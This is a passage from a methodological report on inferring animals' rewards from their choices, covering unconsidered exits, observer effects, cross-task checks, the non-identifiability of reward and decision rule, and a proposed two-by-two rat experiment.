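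An experimenter can test whether a suspected exit affects an animal's choices by blocking it. If the animal then works more, or stops entering the apparatus, the exit did affect its choices and belongs in the model. If nothing changes, the exit may have been unattractive, or the animal may not have noticed it.

### Which options did the animal consider?

Economists have the same problem with shoppers, who rarely look at every product on a shelf. In 1977, Charles Manski wrote the probability of a choice as an average over the lists that the chooser might be considering:

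P(a) = Σ P(C) P(a|C)

Here C is one possible list, P(C) is the probability that the chooser is considering it, and P(a|C) is the probability of choosing a from that list.

Suppose a rat leaves a lever on 5% of occasions. If it always considers leaving, working is worth 2.94 more to it than leaving. If it considers leaving only 10% of the time, it must leave half the times it considers it, so working and leaving are worth the same to it. The 5% rate therefore fits both a rat that strongly prefers working and a rat that is indifferent.

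An experimenter can tell the two rats apart by making the food worse. If this reduces the value of working by 3, the rat that always considers the exit will leave 51% of the time. The other will leave 10% of the time, because it cannot leave more often than it thinks of leaving. This test still assumes that worse food does not itself make the rat look for a way out.

If shoppers consider every product, raising the price of product A shifts demand to B by as much as the same rise in the price of B shifts demand to A. If their attention depends on the products' own prices or features, the two shifts can differ. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl (2021) proved that, for certain models of attention, the size of this difference is enough to work out how often shoppers consider each product, even without a record of what they looked at.

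The equivalent test for the rat compares making the lever's food worse with making the exit better. If the rat considers both options every time, only the difference in value matters, so a change of 1 unit in either should have the same effect. Suppose instead that it considers the exit 10% of the time, rising to 30% when the food disappoints it, and initially values both options equally. Making the exit better by 1 then raises the rate of leaving from 5% to 7%, while making the food worse by 1 raises it from 5% to 22%.

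To run this comparison, the experimenter has to change both options by a known amount on the same scale, for example by offering the same drink at the lever and beyond the door. The method also depends on its assumptions about attention. If worse food makes the rat frustrated as well as more attentive, the frustration will look like attention. A consideration model includes only the options on the full list, so it cannot reveal an exit the researcher never thought of.

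### Recording who was there

Adding an observer to the model is simpler, because it only takes another state variable, but getting the data is difficult. The record should show who was present and when, whether the animal could see, hear or smell them, and who had recently been in the room. The animal also has to be recorded both with and without the observer, preferably in randomised order. Without randomisation, the observer's apparent effect may come from whatever determined when the observer visited, such as feeding times.

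Small effects take many trials to detect. If an observer's presence raises persistence from 50% to 60%, an experiment needs about 390 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that trials are independent. Trials on the same afternoon usually aren't independent, so the number of sessions and animals matters more than the number of trials.

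Even with a perfect record of observers, a researcher can learn how an observer affects the animal only by varying something else, such as the difficulty of the task or whether the animal has an exit.

### Fitting one reward to several tasks

A reward that describes what an animal wants should still apply when the task changes. Changing the task for the mouse at the water spout could therefore distinguish between three rewards that fitted its behaviour in the original task equally well.

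The same comparison can reveal an omission. The test-box animal entered 88% of the time when the door to the nest was open and 12% of the time when it was locked. A model that omits the exit to the nest treats these as the same task. If the researcher fits that model to each condition separately, the estimated value of entering and what follows is +2.02 with the door open and −2.00 with it locked. No single reward can produce both values, so the researcher knows that something is wrong.

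This check requires testing the same animals in at least two tasks, and the researcher must be able to describe correctly what changed between them. It does not identify the cause of a mismatch. The model may omit the option to leave, the animal may not have learned the new rules, or the change may have altered what the animal wants, as adding a companion seems to have done for the rats on methamphetamine. A mismatch can also go unnoticed if the model is flexible. For example, a model with a hidden state could fit the open and locked sessions as two moods.

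Some questions can be answered without inferring a reward. Rawat and Rust distinguish models that infer preferences from simpler models that only summarise behaviour. The simpler models can predict the effect of a policy that has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly varied, so economists inferred car buyers' preferences to predict what a lower tax would do. An experimenter who only wants to know whether opening a door reduces persistence can open it on some days but not others and compare the results.

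### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All these corrections assume something about how the animal turns rewards into choices. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour cannot justify that assumption, even together with a preference for simple explanations. The table gives three accounts of a mouse that waits at a spout 95% of the time.

| What the mouse wants | Value of waiting compared with leaving | Decision rule |
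|---|---|---|
| To wait | +2.94 | Softmax with β = 1, which favours the better option |
| To leave | −2.94 | Softmax with β = −1, which favours the worse option |
| Neither | 0 | A fixed habit of waiting 95% of the time |

More experiments do not help distinguish between these accounts. If the drinks get smaller, a mouse that wants water will wait less often, but so will a mouse that hates water and always favours the worse option, because waiting is no longer so bad. The habit account can fit any result if it includes a different habit for each situation.

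Preferring simpler accounts does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that contains both the reward and the decision rule. Adding only two minus signs turns an account in which the animal wants to wait into one in which it wants to leave. The habit account needs only a description of the behaviour, which every other account also has to generate. The absurd accounts are therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest one. A realistic account may well be longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify which of the animal's choices are mistakes.

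One reply is that the "fixed amount" depends on the programming language and could be large compared with the description of a simple animal. Some practical measure of simplicity might therefore favour the sensible account, but the researcher would have to justify the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the inference needs assumptions that do not come from behaviour, and that people make such assumptions about each other all the time.

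Biology supports some assumptions about what animals want. A species that hated water and reliably chose what it hated would be very unlikely to evolve, so researchers can reasonably assume that a thirsty mouse wants to drink. This reasoning works best for food, water and pain. It helps much less in deciding whether a macaque enjoys being watched, or whether a mouse that has waited 15 seconds wants the food more or is making a mistake.

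Researchers who hope to teach human values to machines have raised a related concern, that the best-fitting model may not have the most accurate reward. Suppose a rat presses a lever 99 times, then chooses a food tray over a door. A model in which the rat simply enjoys pressing gives each press a probability of 99.9% and the choice of food 50%. A better model, in which the rat presses to get food, is slightly wrong about timing and gives each press a probability of 98% and the choice of food 95%. The total log-likelihoods are −0.79 and −2.05, so the wrong model fits better. It would predict that the rat will keep pressing even if a shortcut to the food opens.

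Finer measurements might provide evidence for the better account, since a rat working for food may press faster as the food gets closer. But a complicated model can score worse than a simple one even when it is closer to the truth, because small errors over many routine actions outweigh success at a few important moments. To reduce this risk, a researcher can decide in advance which choices best distinguish the explanations, and test the models on a changed task such as the one with the shortcut.

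### A two-by-two experiment

The following design is original. It separates several explanations of persistence by varying an exit and an observer together.

A rat presses a lever for food. At a signal, it chooses between finishing the remaining presses, sitting still and, if the door to a nest is open, leaving through it. Each choice ends the trial, and the next trial starts at the same time whatever the rat does. A light shows the rat how long it has to wait, since the monkeys' results suggest that animals may not learn such delays unaided. The observer is a familiar rat, kept behind a mesh screen so that it cannot reach the lever, food or door. For sessions without an observer, the experimenter uses a clean, empty compartment and watches by camera.

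Suppose a laboratory has always kept the door closed and an observer present, and its rats finish 88% of trials. The table shows how often they would finish in all four conditions under each of seven explanations. Sitting still is worth 0, and β is 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Explanation | Value of working | Value of leaving | Closed, observed | Closed, alone | Open, observed | Open, alone |
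|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rat likes the work | 2 | −2 | 88% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| It had nothing better to do | 2 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 26% | 26% |
| It considers the exit only 10% of the time | 2 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| The observer makes work more pleasant | 2 observed, −1 alone | −2 | 88% | 27% | 87% | 24% |
| The same, with an attractive exit | 2 observed, −1 alone | 3 | 88% | 27% | 26% | 2% |
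| The observer stops the rat from leaving | 2 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 26% |
| The observer raises β from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 88% | 73% | 26% | 33% |

A rat that likes the work and a rat that overlooks the exit behave in almost the same way. To tell them apart, the experimenter can lead the rat through the open exit before each session, as Lenoir and colleagues made their rats sample both levers. A rat that overlooked the exit should then start to use it.

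Percentages can mislead about whether the exit changes the observer's effect. When the exit is attractive and the observer makes work more pleasant, the chance of finishing rises by 61 percentage points with the door closed and only 24 with it open, but the log-odds of finishing rise by exactly 3 in both cases. Under the softmax rule, the change in log-odds is the same with the door open or closed whenever the observer changes only the reward for working. If the observer instead stops the rat from leaving, the log-odds don't change with the door closed and rise by about 3 with it open. If the observer raises β, they rise by 1 with the door closed and fall by 0.35 with it open.

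An 80% chance of detecting the difference between those last two figures would require about 105 independent trials in each condition. The experimenter can open or close the door from trial to trial but should change the observer only between sessions, because scent lingers, so the real experiment would need many sessions and several rats. The rats' moods would also complicate the result. If a rat is keen on some trials and reluctant on others, the changes in log-odds can be unequal even when the observer affects only the reward.

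The four conditions do not test for a sunk cost effect, which would raise persistence in all of them and make the rat seem to like the work. To test for it, the experimenter can vary how many presses the rat makes before the signal, for example 5 or 40, and always require 20 more afterwards. The computer should pick the number at random, and the rat should have no way to quit before the signal. The experimenter also has to count any trials in which a rat still stops pressing early. A rat that cares only about what lies ahead should finish equally often after 5 presses and after 40, unless the extra work has tired it or it has learned to expect more food after a long start.

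The researcher can then fit a reward to three of the conditions and predict the fourth. For example, the rats might finish 88% of trials with the door closed and an observer present, 27% with the door closed and no observer, and 26% with the door open and an observer present. A model in which the observer changes only the reward for working would predict that they finish 2% with the door open and no observer. If they finish 26% of those trials, the model is wrong.
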